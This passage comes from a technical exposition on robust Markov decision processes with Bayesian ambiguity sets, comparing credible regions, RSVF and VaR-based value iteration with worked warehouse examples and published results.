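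The radius of 0.277 was also estimated from samples. Numerical integration over the posterior shows that this ball contains only about 74% of the probability. An L1 ball with true 80% coverage needs a radius of about 0.31, and its floor is approximately zero. The corrected comparison is therefore 0.153 against roughly zero, which is slightly worse for the credible region than the printed comparison.

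Much of this loss comes from the shape of the ball. The posterior standard deviations of p₁ and p₂ are both about 0.106, but that of p₃ is only 0.045. The radius mostly reflects uncertainty about how probability is split between the two good states, although that split does not affect the return. The opponent can use the whole radius to raise p₃. An ellipse scaled to the posterior covariance, with roughly 80% coverage, gives a floor of about 0.09, which recovers a little over half of the loss. The rest comes from requiring 80% coverage in two dimensions when the return depends on only one.

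In a conference poster, Petrik and Russell give another example, with a Dirichlet(5, 7, 2) posterior, next-state values of 10, 5 and −1, and an 80% target. They report a VaR of 5.8 and a credible-region floor of 2.1, but these figures exaggerate the gap. The expected next value has mean 5.93 and standard deviation 0.94, so the 80% VaR is close to 5.15. Their L1 radius of 0.8 is also too large, because it lets the opponent move 0.4 of the probability, which is more than three posterior standard deviations for any of the three entries.

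### A smallest set for every value function

If an ordinary credible region is too large, a planner may look for the smallest set that still gives a valid lower bound for each value vector. Gupta studies this question for robust optimization in general, where a decision must satisfy a constraint that depends on unknown parameters. A set meets Gupta's posterior feasibility guarantee at level α if each decision that satisfies the constraint for all parameters in the set also satisfies it under the true parameters with posterior probability at least 1 − α.

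Gupta assumes that a finite number of parameters describe the unknown distribution and that the constraint function is concave in them. The expected next value is linear in the transition probabilities, so a lower bound on it meets the concavity assumption. For closed convex sets, Gupta shows that the guarantee holds for all concave constraints exactly when it holds for all linear ones. The guarantee for linear constraints is the separate guarantee, which requires that the worst case m(v) not exceed the VaR for any v.

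Constructing such a set by intersecting the exact half-spaces for every v can produce floors that are too high, because the half-spaces for other vectors may remove models that the floor for v depends on. For example, if the two-depot agency orders ambitiously at both depots, the floor for each depot alone is 10 at α = 0.05, because each supplier has only a 4% probability of being unreliable. The half-spaces for the north and south exclude returns of 0 at their respective depots, leaving only the model with 10 at both. The worst-case average is then 10, but the correct floor on the average is 5.

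The worst case over a set is always a concave function of v, so a smallest set exists only if the VaR is also concave in v, which it need not be. (Gupta works with upper quantiles, for which the condition is convexity.) For Dirichlet posteriors with two outcomes, a smallest set always exists. It is the interval between the α and 1 − α quantiles, which is 0.12 to 0.53 in the warehouse. Gupta proves that with three or more outcomes, some datasets have no smallest set.

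A planner can still use a set somewhat larger than the ideal. One of Gupta's constructions needs only the posterior mean and covariance, and its floor is √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations below the mean, as in the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Another applies only to Dirichlet posteriors and contains every p for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior mean from p is at most ln(1/α)/φ, where φ is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. Both have the separate guarantee at any sample size. In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, the first gives a floor of 0.077 and the second gives 0.029. Both floors are higher than the L1 ball's but far below 0.153.

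### The normal case

When the posterior is normal, the obstacle disappears and the sizes of the sets have simple formulas. Let p̃ have mean p̄ and covariance Σ. For a fixed v, the expected next value p̃·v is a normal random variable with mean p̄·v and standard deviation √(vᵀΣv). Its VaR is

VaR_α[p̃·v] = p̄·v − z √(vᵀΣv),

where z is the 1 − α quantile of the standard normal distribution, or 1.645 at α = 0.05.

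Let 𝒫 be the ellipsoid of all p with (p − p̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(p − p̄) ≤ c². The radius c measures distance from the mean in posterior standard deviations. (The entries of p sum to 1, so Σ has an inverse only within the S − 1 dimensions in which p can vary.) The worst case over this ellipsoid is p̄·v − c√(vᵀΣv), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When c = z, it equals the VaR for every v. No smaller convex set can have the separate guarantee, because its worst case would exceed the VaR for some v.

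A credible region of the same shape needs a different radius, because the ellipsoid must contain p̃ with probability 1 − α. The squared distance of p̃ from the mean is the sum of S − 1 independent squared standard normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. The radius must therefore be the square root of the 1 − α quantile of that distribution.

With three states and α = 0.05, the credible ellipsoid has radius 2.45 instead of 1.645. When the warehouse has low stock, the posterior is Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) and the next-state values are 10, 15 and 20, so the expected next value has mean 15.8 and standard deviation 1.15. Its 95% lower bound is 13.9 under the normal approximation, but the credible ellipsoid gives 12.9. The planner loses this difference of about one unit, discounted by γ, at every step.

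The loss grows with the number of possible next states. Each ratio below is the radius of the credible ellipsoid divided by the sufficient radius z. The failure probability is the probability that the ellipsoid's lower bound does not hold for a value vector fixed in advance.

| States | Credible radius, α = 0.05 | Failure probability, α = 0.05 | Ratio, α = 0.05 | Ratio, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
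| 2 | 1.96 | 0.025 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 0.0004 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 4.28 | 0.00001 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 51 | 8.22 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.0 | 3.0 |

With 51 states, a planner who accepts a 5% risk of failure at one state-action pair gets a floor from the credible region that almost never fails. The region needs a large radius because a posterior draw deviates a little in each of 50 directions, which puts it about √50, or 7, standard deviations from the mean overall. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the same draw is typically within one or two standard deviations. An ellipsoid of radius 1.645 therefore contains almost no posterior draws when there are 51 states, and only about 1.2% of them when there are 11, yet it still gives a 95% floor for each value vector considered separately.

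### Strict confidence levels

The ratio falls as α decreases because most of the credible radius does not depend on α. With 51 states, the radius must be about 7 to contain half of the draws, and the distance of a draw from the mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 therefore raises the credible radius by 13%, from 8.22 to 9.31, while z rises by 88%, from 1.645 to 3.090. When there are many states, the ratio is approximately √(S − 1)/z + 0.7.

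Robust planning uses strict confidence levels at individual states. For 95% confidence in the whole return with 51 states, the planner sets α = δ/S = 0.05/51, or about 0.001, at each state. The ratio is then 3.0, compared with 5.0 at α = 0.05. With 1,001 states, the ratio is about 20 at α = 0.05 but only about 9 at α = 0.05/1,001. The literature reports that the ratio grows with √S for a fixed α, but the union bound slows this growth because it lowers α as S increases.

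Strict levels also affect the choice between Gupta's two constructions. As the amount of data grows, the Kullback–Leibler set approaches 1.49 times the ideal size at α = 0.05 and 1.20 times at α = 0.001, for any number of states. In this limit, it is the same size as the credible ellipsoid when there are three states and smaller when there are four or more. The set built from the mean and covariance is 2.65 times the ideal size at α = 0.05 but more than 10 times at α = 0.001. At the levels that a union bound requires, it would be larger than the credible region it was meant to replace, even with 51 states.

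### Gupta's theorem

With enough data, transition posteriors are close to normal. Gupta relies on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate, for any prior whose density is positive and continuous around the true parameters. The true parameters must also lie in the interior of the set of possible values, which for transition vectors means that every next state in the model has a positive probability.

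Under these assumptions, Gupta proves that the ellipsoid of radius z is asymptotically the smallest convex set with the posterior feasibility guarantee. Increasing the radius by any small margin, such as 1%, gives an ellipsoid that has the guarantee with a probability that tends to 1 as the log grows. With a probability that also tends to 1, every convex set that has the guarantee contains the ellipsoid with its radius reduced by the same margin. The theorem does not establish either result for a log of a given size, and the ellipsoid of radius z will generally not have the guarantee on a finite log.

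Gupta also proves that any credible region must extend beyond this ellipsoid, in at least one direction, by at least approximately the ratio in the table. For sets that bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence or a similar measure, at the radius planners commonly use, the same excess appears in every direction. Lobo and colleagues adapt the result to MDPs. One sentence in their paper inverts the ratio, dividing the radius of the VaR set by that of the credible region, but their theorems give it correctly, with the credible region larger.

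The theorem shows that a credible region is larger than the target requires in at least one direction, but all the excess could lie in directions that do not matter for v̂, as it does in the half-space for a known value vector. The theorem therefore rules out a credible region that is small for all value functions, but not one that is small for the planner's own value function.

The gap can also be smaller than the number of states suggests. If the model allows an action to lead to only four of the 51 states, the posterior for that action varies in three dimensions, and the ratio at α = 0.001 is 1.3 instead of 3.0. The stock problem with an unknown mean demand has only one uncertain number, so with enough data the ratio at α = 0.05 is about 1.2 however many stock levels there are. The potential gain is largest when many next states are possible and the prior says little about how their probabilities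 relate.

Concavity is also essential. Gupta gives a convex quadratic constraint for which any set with the guarantee must be about as large as a credible region. In an MDP, the planner cannot apply the theorem directly to the return because, as the donor example showed, the return is not a concave function of the whole transition model. The Bellman argument avoids this problem by reducing the floor on the return to a separate inequality at each state that is linear in the transition probabilities.

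### The gap in simulations

Petrik and Russell tested the difference at a single state-action pair with five possible next states, whose values they fixed at 1 to 5. They drew true models from a uniform Dirichlet prior, simulated 200 datasets of each size and computed 95% floors. A correctly calibrated floor should exceed the true expected value in 5% of trials. The floors from Hoeffding sets and credible regions never exceeded it, while the floor from a set fitted to the known values did in about 5% of trials. The result for credible regions is nearly the same as in the normal case, where the floor from a 95% credible ellipsoid over five states fails with a probability of only 0.1%.

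Gupta's simulations show that using a larger set than necessary can reduce returns. An investor chooses among 12 industry portfolios. The 72 possible monthly outcomes are equally likely, but the investor doesn't know this and has to estimate their probabilities. The investor maximizes the worst-case expected return while keeping the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes below 3%, using sets with a failure level of 10%. In the normal case, a credible ellipsoid of this dimension is about seven times the ideal size, while the Kullback–Leibler set is 1.7 times the ideal size. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of each size, portfolios from the sets with credible-region radii stayed within the risk limit but earned little. For some datasets of around 250 observations, investors using these sets could guarantee meeting the limit only by investing nothing. Portfolios from Gupta's smaller sets stayed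 within the limit in at least 90% of the datasets and earned considerably more.

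## How can an ambiguity set be fitted to the value function?

The lower bound on return only has to hold for the planner's own value function, but that function is unknown until the planner has chosen an ambiguity set and solved the robust MDP. One approach is to guess the value function, build a small set for it, solve the robust MDP, check the solution, and repeat if the check fails. Another is to use the guess only to choose the shape of a credible region that is valid for every value function. A poor guess then reduces the return somewhat but never invalidates the lower bound.

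### The models that make a floor safe

The guess-and-check method is called RSVF, short for robustification with sensible value functions. Russel and Petrik introduced it in a short paper, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), and developed it the following year in *Beyond Confidence Regions*.

Take one value vector v and one state-action pair, where the planner tolerates a failure probability of α = δ/(SA). The highest valid floor on the expected next value is the posterior quantile g = VaR_α[p̃·v]. RSVF uses the half-space of models whose expected next value is at or below this quantile:

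K(v) = { p : p·v ≤ g }

K(v) contains the models pessimistic enough to make an ambiguity set safe. According to a lemma in Petrik and Russell, an ambiguity set gives a valid floor for v, with probability at least 1 − α, exactly when it contains at least one model from K(v). The half-space in the previous section lay on the other side of K(v)'s boundary and was the largest set whose worst case equals g.

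To prove this, consider two cases. If the set contains a model q from K(v), the worst case over the set is at most q·v, which is at most g. The true expected value is at least g with probability 1 − α or more, so the worst case is a valid floor. If the set contains no model from K(v), its worst case is above g. Because g is by definition the highest floor that holds with the required probability, this worst case is not a valid floor.

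In the one-period warehouse, the agency's 95% floor on the probability of having stock was 0.47, so K(v) contains every model in which the warehouse ends empty with probability 0.53 or more. A set containing only the model with p₁ = 0.53 gives exactly this floor, even though the set has zero posterior probability. A planner who knew v in advance could therefore solve an ordinary MDP with one suitably pessimistic model for each state-action pair, without needing a region.

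### One ball for several value vectors

The planner does not know v in advance, so RSVF keeps a list of candidates v₁, …, v_k and looks for a set that is safe for all of them. It uses the L1 ball with the smallest radius that meets every half-space K(vᵢ). A linear program finds this ball by choosing a center θ, a radius t and one model qᵢ for each candidate:

minimize t subject to qᵢ·vᵢ ≤ gᵢ and ‖qᵢ − θ‖₁ ≤ t for every i

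Here θ and each qᵢ must be probability vectors. With 20 states and ten candidates, the program has about 420 variables, including those that represent the absolute values. The planner solves one such program for every state-action pair in every round.

Petrik and Russell illustrate the construction with the Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior, a 90% target and the value vectors (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). In the warehouse example, the first vector assigns value only to ending the period with full stock. The second assigns 2 to ending it empty and 1 to ending it with low stock. They draw the sets without giving the numbers, which are easy to work out.

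The probability of full stock, p₃, follows a Beta(6, 7) distribution, whose 10% quantile is 0.288. The 10% quantile of 2p₁ + p₂ is 0.550. The ball must therefore contain a model with p₃ at most 0.288 and a model with 2p₁ + p₂ at most 0.550. No single model meets both conditions, because if p₃ is at most 0.288, then p₁ + p₂, and therefore 2p₁ + p₂, is at least 0.712. The smallest L1 distance between a model that meets the first condition and one that meets the second is 0.32. One pair at this distance is (0.08, 0.63, 0.29) and (0, 0.55, 0.45). The smallest ball has half that distance, 0.16, as its radius and can be centered halfway between these two models, at (0.04, 0.59, 0.37).

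The worst-case values over this ball are 0.288 for the first vector and 0.550 for the second, the highest lower bounds possible. A 90% credible ball around the posterior mean needs a radius of about 0.5 and gives lower bounds of only about 0.21 and 0.34.

But the fitted ball poorly describes what the planner believes. It contains less than 2% of the posterior probability and excludes the posterior mean, (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). Every model in it gives low stock a probability of at least 0.51, so for a third value vector, (0, 1, 0), which rewards only low stock, the ball would give a floor of 0.51. The posterior probability that this floor holds is below 2%. The ball is exactly right for two value vectors but badly wrong for this one, so RSVF has to check whichever value function the optimization produces.

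### The RSVF loop

The full method runs as follows.

1. Solve the MDP with the posterior mean model, and take its value function as the first candidate.
2. At each state-action pair, compute the expected next value of each candidate under every posterior draw, and read off the quantile gᵢ.
3. Solve the linear program at each pair to find the smallest ball that meets all the half-spaces.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls. This gives a policy and its robust value function v̂.
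5. Check whether every ball contains a model from K(v̂). If so, stop and report the policy with its robust return. Otherwise, add v̂ to the candidates and return to step 2.

The check takes little computation because it only compares the worst case that the planner has just computed for v̂ with the posterior quantile for v̂. If the loop stops, the lemma gives a valid lower bound at each state-action pair. The union bound and the Bellman argument from the previous section then give a lower bound on the return with probability at least 1 − δ.

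This theorem establishes that the floor is safe, but the floor could still be low. Petrik and Russell point out that a planner could assume the lowest possible reward in every period and report min r/(1 − γ), which is just as safe. Their fitted ball is never larger than the credible ball, because the credible ball also meets every half-space and is therefore feasible for the linear program. However, the fitted ball may lie elsewhere, so its smaller radius does not guarantee a higher floor.

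The loop may also never stop, since each new set can produce a value function for which that set is unsafe. Russel and Petrik wrote in 2018 that the value functions cannot increase from one round to the next, and suggested stopping once they fall below those of the credible region. The construction does not seem to rule out an increase. The linear program computes each ball afresh, so the new ball can leave out a low-value model that the old one contained, which would raise the worst-case value.

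The 2019 paper does not repeat the claim. Its preprint suggests limiting the number of rounds and then using credible balls at the pairs that still fail the check. The implementation in the published version switches to credible regions after 100 rounds. Switching at every pair is safe, but switching at only some changes v̂, so the planner would have to repeat the check at the others before reporting a floor.

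The versions also differ in how they define the quantile, which matters to anyone who programs the method. The published NeurIPS version defines K(v) with VaR at level 1 − δ/(SA), but elsewhere it uses VaR at level 0.05 to mean the lower 5% quantile. Read literally, the definition of K(v) would therefore use the upper tail, and sets that are far too optimistic would pass the check. The preprint explicitly defines g as the lower quantile, as the proof requires.

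The 2018 linear program requires each qᵢ to lie on the boundary of its half-space, where qᵢ·vᵢ = gᵢ, while the 2019 program allows any point in the half-space. With a single candidate, every model in K(v) therefore solves the 2019 program with radius zero, including the worst possible model. The 2018 version avoids this problem by keeping the first candidate's floor exactly at the quantile.

### Tests of RSVF

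The fitted set in the five-state simulation at the end of the previous section came from one round of RSVF with the correct value vector supplied. Its 5% failure rate matched the target. This confirms that the calculation works, but it does not test the loop. The preprint gives the failure rate, but the main text of the published version omits it.

Petrik and Russell tested the loop on RiverSwim with a uniform prior, up to 100 observations for each state, and 100 simulated datasets of each size. They measured the gap between the reported floor and the best return under the true model. The gap was clearly smaller for RSVF than for credible regions. None of the robust methods reported a floor that was too high. If RSVF's floors failed 5% of the time, the chance of no failures in 100 datasets would be only 0.6%, so RSVF was still more cautious than the target required.

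In their other test, a manager decides in each period whether to apply a treatment that slows the growth of an invasive species' population. The state is a noisy estimate of the population, divided into 20 levels, and the prior is an exponential growth model with normally distributed parameters. In the 2018 paper, RSVF's gap was almost half that of the credible region. Again no robust method had any violations, which Russel and Petrik attributed to the union bound, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity. The target level in the 2019 version is unclear, because the text gives 95% for all experiments but the figure caption gives 90%.

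Neither version reports how long the loop took or how often it had to fall back on credible regions. The NeurIPS reviewers of Petrik and Russell noticed that the paper did not report how much computation the method needs. One of them also objected that the paper did not analyze how tight the floors are and that its experiments were very basic. The same reviewer noted that the mean model did better than RSVF in every test. This counts less against RSVF than it seems to, because the tests measure how close a reported number comes to the best true return, and an estimate of the mean will usually come closer than a floor. The reviewer reasonably suggested using problems in which ignoring the uncertainty leads to bad outcomes, and showing that the robust policies do better there.

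The same reviewer asked why a planner with an accurate prior should use a robust method instead of maximizing the expected return over the posterior. A robust planner and one who maximizes expected return have different goals, as with policies A and B in the first section. The reviewer's point about the prior is harder to answer, because RSVF leaves less margin than a credible region for an error in the prior.

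### A bound on the lost return

Behzadian and colleagues, a group that includes both authors of RSVF, supplied a bound on the lost return in 2021, although for credible regions and not for RSVF. For each state-action pair, let z be the vector of rewards plus discounted next-state values, so that z = r + γv̂. The span of the ambiguity set along z is the difference between the highest and the lowest p·z over all models p in the set. If y* is the best value of the percentile criterion and ρ̂ is the floor from the robust MDP, then

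0 ≤ y* − ρ̂ ≤ (largest span at any state-action pair) / (1 − γ)

The left-hand inequality restates that the robust value is a lower bound on the achievable value. For the right-hand inequality, suppose the set contains the true model, and consider the policy that is best under that model. The robust value v̂(s) is at least the worst-case value of that policy's action in s. The true expected value of the same action, computed with v̂ for the next states, exceeds this worst case by at most the span. This error can recur in every period, so the discounted total is at most the span times (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the span divided by 1 − γ.

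The best return under the true model is therefore at most ρ̂ plus this total, with probability at least 1 − δ. When δ is below one half, y* cannot exceed this bound either. If it did, some policy would earn at least y* under a group of models that also has probability at least 1 − δ. That group would have to include a model whose best return is within the bound, which is a contradiction. The argument requires the true model to be in the set, so it does not extend to RSVF's balls, which may contain almost none of the posterior probability.

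The bound's numerical value is of little use. In the warehouse with low stock, a 95% L1 ball has a radius of about 0.57, and the expected next value ranges from 12.9 to 18.6 over the ball. Discounting reduces this span to about 5.2, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 gives a bound of 52, although the values of the three stock levels only range from 10 to 20. One reason the bound is so loose is that the proof compares the floor with the return of a planner who knows the true model, which no policy chosen in advance can be expected to match. The bound is more useful for designing ambiguity sets, because it depends on the set's width in the direction of the values and not on its volume.

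### Weights from a formula

Behzadian and colleagues make the set narrower in that direction by giving each next state a weight. The weighted L1 distance of a model from the posterior mean p̄ is the sum of wᵢ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ|, and the weighted L∞ distance is the largest of these terms. For a fixed limit on the distance, the opponent can change a state's probability less if its weight is higher.

Adding a constant to every entry of z does not change the difference in expected value between two models, because their probabilities both sum to 1. The planner can therefore subtract any number λ from z. If the set contains every model within weighted distance ψ of the mean, the span satisfies

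span ≤ 2ψ maxᵢ |zᵢ − λ| / wᵢ for L1 balls,

span ≤ 2ψ Σᵢ |zᵢ − λ| / wᵢ for L∞ balls.

Raising all the weights together would shrink the set toward a point and both bounds toward zero, so the method requires the squares of the weights to sum to 1. For L1 balls, the maximum is lowest when all the ratios are equal, so the best wᵢ is proportional to |zᵢ − λ|. For L∞ balls, setting the derivatives to zero makes the best wᵢ proportional to the cube root of |zᵢ − λ|. Both rules make the set tighter at states with values far from λ than at states with values near it.

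The pseudocode in Behzadian and colleagues is easy to misread because each formula is labeled by the norm in the span bound, which is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. The rule for L1 balls is therefore labeled ∞, and the cube-root rule for L∞ balls is labeled 1.

### Re-sizing the set

The condition on the squared weights does not preserve the posterior probability of the set, so the planner has to set the size again after choosing the weights. The whole method takes one pass:

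1. Solve the MDP with the posterior mean model and compute z for each state-action pair.
2. Compute the weights from the formula.
3. Find the new ψ from the posterior draws as for an ordinary credible ball, but with the weighted distance.
4. Solve the robust MDP with the resulting sets.

(The published algorithm also computes the size of an unweighted ball first, but the formulas for the weights do not use it.)

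The last step resizes every set so that it is again a credible region. The values in step 1 come from the mean model and may differ from the robust values in step 4. If they do, the set's shape is not quite right, but the lower bound is still valid because the set covers the true model with the required probability, so the method doesn't need to iterate. The limit on credible regions still applies, so the weighted set's lower bound can approach the posterior quantile but not exceed it. The frequentist version of the guarantee also requires that the weights not depend on the data used for sizing.

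In the warehouse with low stock, the next-state values are 10, 15 and 20. With λ at the midpoint of 15, empty and full stock get equal weights and low stock gets a weight of zero, or in practice a tiny positive one. The set then limits the total change in the probabilities of empty and full stock. If it is sized to contain 95% of the posterior, it gives a floor of about 13.5 on the expected next value, compared with about 12.9 for the unweighted ball and about 13.9 for the posterior quantile. Most of the remaining gap to the quantile arises because the set is symmetric about the mean, so about half of the 5% it excludes is made up of better-than-average models.

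The choice of λ can matter more than this example suggests. Behzadian and colleagues use the midpoint of the highest and lowest z for L1 balls and the median for the other norm, since these values minimize the bound when all weights are equal. They report that optimizing λ further gave no significant gain in preliminary experiments.

In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, however, the rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1 are all 0.625 from their midpoint, so the weights are equal and the ball does not change. The weights printed for this example are in the proportions 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which correspond to λ = 0. If the set has exactly 80% coverage, they raise the floor from roughly zero to about 0.08. Setting λ to the median, 0.25, would leave only the probability of the bad state in the distance and raise the floor to about 0.13, close to the ceiling of 0.153. A planner can quickly compute the floor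 for several values of λ, and every resulting set is still a credible region.

### Results on five problems

Behzadian and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted sets on the five test problems from the second section, with δ = 0.05. The losses are again relative to the best return under the mean model. The table also gives the floors, which come from the paper's appendix.

| Test problem | Loss, uniform L1 | Loss, optimized L1 | Floor, uniform L1 | Floor, optimized L1 | Mean-model return |
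|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 25,252 | 47,284 | 63,080 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | −42.0 | −23.7 | −16.79 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 1.84 | −25,741 | −12,200 | −4,127 |
| Inventory management | 0.97 | 0.90 | 3.64 | 15.0 | 163.1 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 3.82 | 8.25 | 11.11 |

The weights reduced the loss on every problem. Behzadian and colleagues report a geometric-mean improvement of 2.8 times, which matches the two loss columns. However, some losses implied by the floors in the appendix differ from those columns. For cart-pole they are about 0.66 and 0.26 instead of 0.77 and 0.12, and for the optimized set on the population problem the loss is 1.96 instead of 1.84. Recomputed from the floors, the geometric mean is about 2.3, still a substantial improvement for a method that adds only a formula and a second sort.

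The L∞ sets also improved on all five problems. They did slightly better than the L1 sets on machine replacement and inventory management and worse on the other three. The researchers also tried a conic program that minimizes a tighter bound on the span but takes more computation. Its floors were lower than those from the simple formula on every problem. Frequentist sets improved by a factor of 1.6, mostly because of machine replacement, where the loss fell from 5.83 to 1.05. The frequentist L1 losses hardly changed on the population, inventory and cart-pole problems. The baselines did not include RSVF, and Lobo and colleagues later made the first direct comparison of the two methods.

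The normalized losses can be misleading for individual problems. In inventory management, the guaranteed return rose fourfold, from 3.64 to 15.0, while the normalized loss fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. The new guarantee was still less than a tenth of the 163.1 expected under the mean model, so a manager might reasonably consider it either a large improvement or nearly as useless as the old one. On the population problem, the normalized loss fell by almost two thirds, but the guaranteed cost was still about three times the cost under the mean model.

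The losses also depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision and raises the floor and the mean-model return equally, but it changes the denominator of the loss. If a constant raised both inventory returns by 1,000, the losses would be 0.14 and 0.13. Comparing losses across problems therefore means little, although the ratio of two methods' losses on the same problem does not change.

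That ratio can also understate the improvement, because each loss includes a part that no policy could avoid. If no policy could achieve a loss below 0.20 on RiverSwim with 95% confidence, the avoidable loss would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.05, a factor of 8 instead of 2.4. The results do not show how much of the gain comes from a better policy and how much from a tighter floor on a similar one. The difference would matter to a manager because only a better policy changes what happens after deployment.

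A more serious problem is that, according to the appendix, each Bayesian set came from only 20 posterior draws. RiverSwim has 12 state-action pairs, so for 95% joint coverage each set should contain 99.6% of the posterior for its pair. With 20 draws, the planner can do no better than take the largest distance, which covers about 95% on average. If the 12 pairs are independent, the probability that all the sets contain the true model is then about 56%. For cart-pole, which has 200 states, the joint coverage would be practically zero.

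The coverage argument no longer proves that the floors hold with 95% probability, though they still may, because covering the true model is sufficient but not necessary. The comparison is also not quite even. An unweighted ball has a great deal of slack in the direction of the values, so its floor can hold even when the radius is too small. The weights remove much of that slack, so the optimized floors are more likely to be too high. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 samples for each state-action pair in their experiments, which would be enough for the quantile on RiverSwim but still too few for cart-pole.

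## Can a planner use posterior quantiles without building a set?

A robust planner uses an ambiguity set to get one number for each state and action, the worst expected value over the models in the set. When the set is a credible region, this number is never higher than the posterior quantile of the expected value, which the planner can compute directly from posterior draws. Lobo and colleagues therefore don't build a set, and instead run value iteration with the quantile in place of the worst case. This still gives a lower bound on the return that holds with the required probability.

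### The VaR Bellman operator

For a value vector v, the new value of state s is

(Tv)(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ r(s, a) + γ p̃(s, a)·v ]

where p̃(s, a) is the uncertain transition vector of that state and action. The planner computes the bracket under every posterior draw, takes the α-quantile of the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest quantile. Lobo and colleagues call T the VaR Bellman operator.

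In this example, the warehouse has low stock, the next-state values are 10, 15 and 20, and γ = 0.9. The agency can place a standard order, which has a reward of 0.6, or an express order with a more dependable supplier, which costs more and has a reward of −0.4. The table gives five illustrative draws, each with the probabilities of ending the period empty, low and full, followed by the value of the bracket.

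| Draw | Standard order | Value | Express order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 15.00 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 14.45 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 13.88 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | 14.00 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 15.45 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 14.23 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 13.65 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 14.68 |
| 5 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.60 | 16.13 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 14.90 |

At α = 0.2, one draw in five may fall below the floor, so the quantile is the second-lowest value. With M draws, it is the (⌊αM⌋ + 1)-th lowest value. The quantile is 13.88 for the standard order and 14.23 for the express order, so the update selects the express order and gives low stock a value of 14.23. A planner who averaged over the draws would choose the standard order, because its mean is 14.82, compared with 14.45 for the express order.

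The second draw supplies the quantile for the standard order, and the third supplies the quantile for the express order. The planner makes the same calculation for empty and full stock, then repeats all three calculations with the new values. The draw that supplies a quantile can change from one round to the next.

### Why the updates converge

The proof uses two properties of the quantile. First, raising the numbers in a list cannot lower its quantile. If u is at least as high as v in every state, then the bracket is at least as high with u as with v under every draw, because probabilities are never negative. The quantiles are therefore at least as high with u, and so is their maximum, which means Tu is at least Tv in every state. Second, adding a constant to every number in a list adds the same constant to its quantile. Adding c to all next-state values adds γc to the bracket under every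 draw, because the probabilities sum to 1, so it also adds γc to the quantile and to the maximum.

Suppose that u and v differ by at most c in any state, so that v − c ≤ u ≤ v + c. Applying T gives Tv − γc ≤ Tu ≤ Tv + γc. Each update therefore shrinks the largest difference between two value vectors to at most γ times its previous size, as in ordinary value iteration. T leaves fixed points unchanged, so it could not bring two different ones closer together, and only one can exist. The updates converge to it from any starting point.

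The VaR method removes the circularity that made the fitted guarantee hard to use. It recomputes the quantiles for the current values in every round, so the quantiles and values converge together. RSVF, the guess-and-check method of Petrik and Russel, instead solves a complete robust MDP before it revises its sets, and its loop may never stop.

### From quantiles to a floor on the return

Let v̂ be the fixed point and π̂ the policy that takes the maximizing action in each state. In any one state, the true expected next value of v̂ is at least its posterior quantile with probability 1 − α, by the definition of VaR. If this holds in every state, the Bellman argument for fitted sets applies, and v̂ is a lower bound on the true value function of π̂. Setting α = δ/S makes the probability that it fails in at least one state at most δ, by the union bound.

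As with credible regions, a Bayesian planner can divide δ by the number of states, S, rather than the number of state-action pairs, because π̂ takes only one action in each state. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, α is 0.001. The bound cannot fail in a state whose transitions are known, so S needs to count only the other states. In the donor example, only the transition vector containing the renewal probability is uncertain, so α can equal δ. The 5% quantile of the renewal probability is about 0.57, so the fixed point satisfies v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.57v. The solution, about 2.06, is exactly the 5% quantile of the return.

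The floor holds for all state values at once, which is more than the percentile criterion requires. It is also the highest floor of this kind. If another policy has the fixed point u under its own quantile updates, then u ≤ Tu, and applying T repeatedly raises u toward v̂.

Lobo and colleagues state the guarantee for every policy, but their proof covers only policies that take a single action in each state. The guarantee can fail for a policy that randomizes. Suppose a planner flips a coin to choose between two orders, each of which returns 10, or 0 if its supplier is unreliable. As with the two depots, each supplier has a 4% probability of being the only unreliable one. At α = 0.05 both orders' quantiles are 10, and so is their average, but the coin flip's expected return is 10 with a probability of only 92%. The algorithm always produces a policy without randomization, so its floor is unaffected.

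In general, v̂ is not the VaR of the return, because no ordinary Bellman equation computes that quantity. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) studies the same update and writes out what its fixed point measures. At each step, this fixed point takes a posterior quantile of the reward and continuation value that follow, with a new, independent draw of the transition vector, whereas the true model stays the same throughout. Benyamine and colleagues mention such nested risk measures as a way to keep using dynamic programming. The result, however, no longer depends only on the distribution of the return.

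### The algorithm and the number of draws

The full method is short.

1. Draw M complete models from the posterior and keep them for the whole computation.
2. Start with a value of zero in every state.
3. For each state and action, compute the reward plus discounted next value under all M models, and find the α-quantile.
4. Set each state's value to the highest quantile among its actions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ.

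The final values are within ε of the fixed point for these M draws. Drawing new models in every round would change the operator, so the convergence proof would no longer apply.

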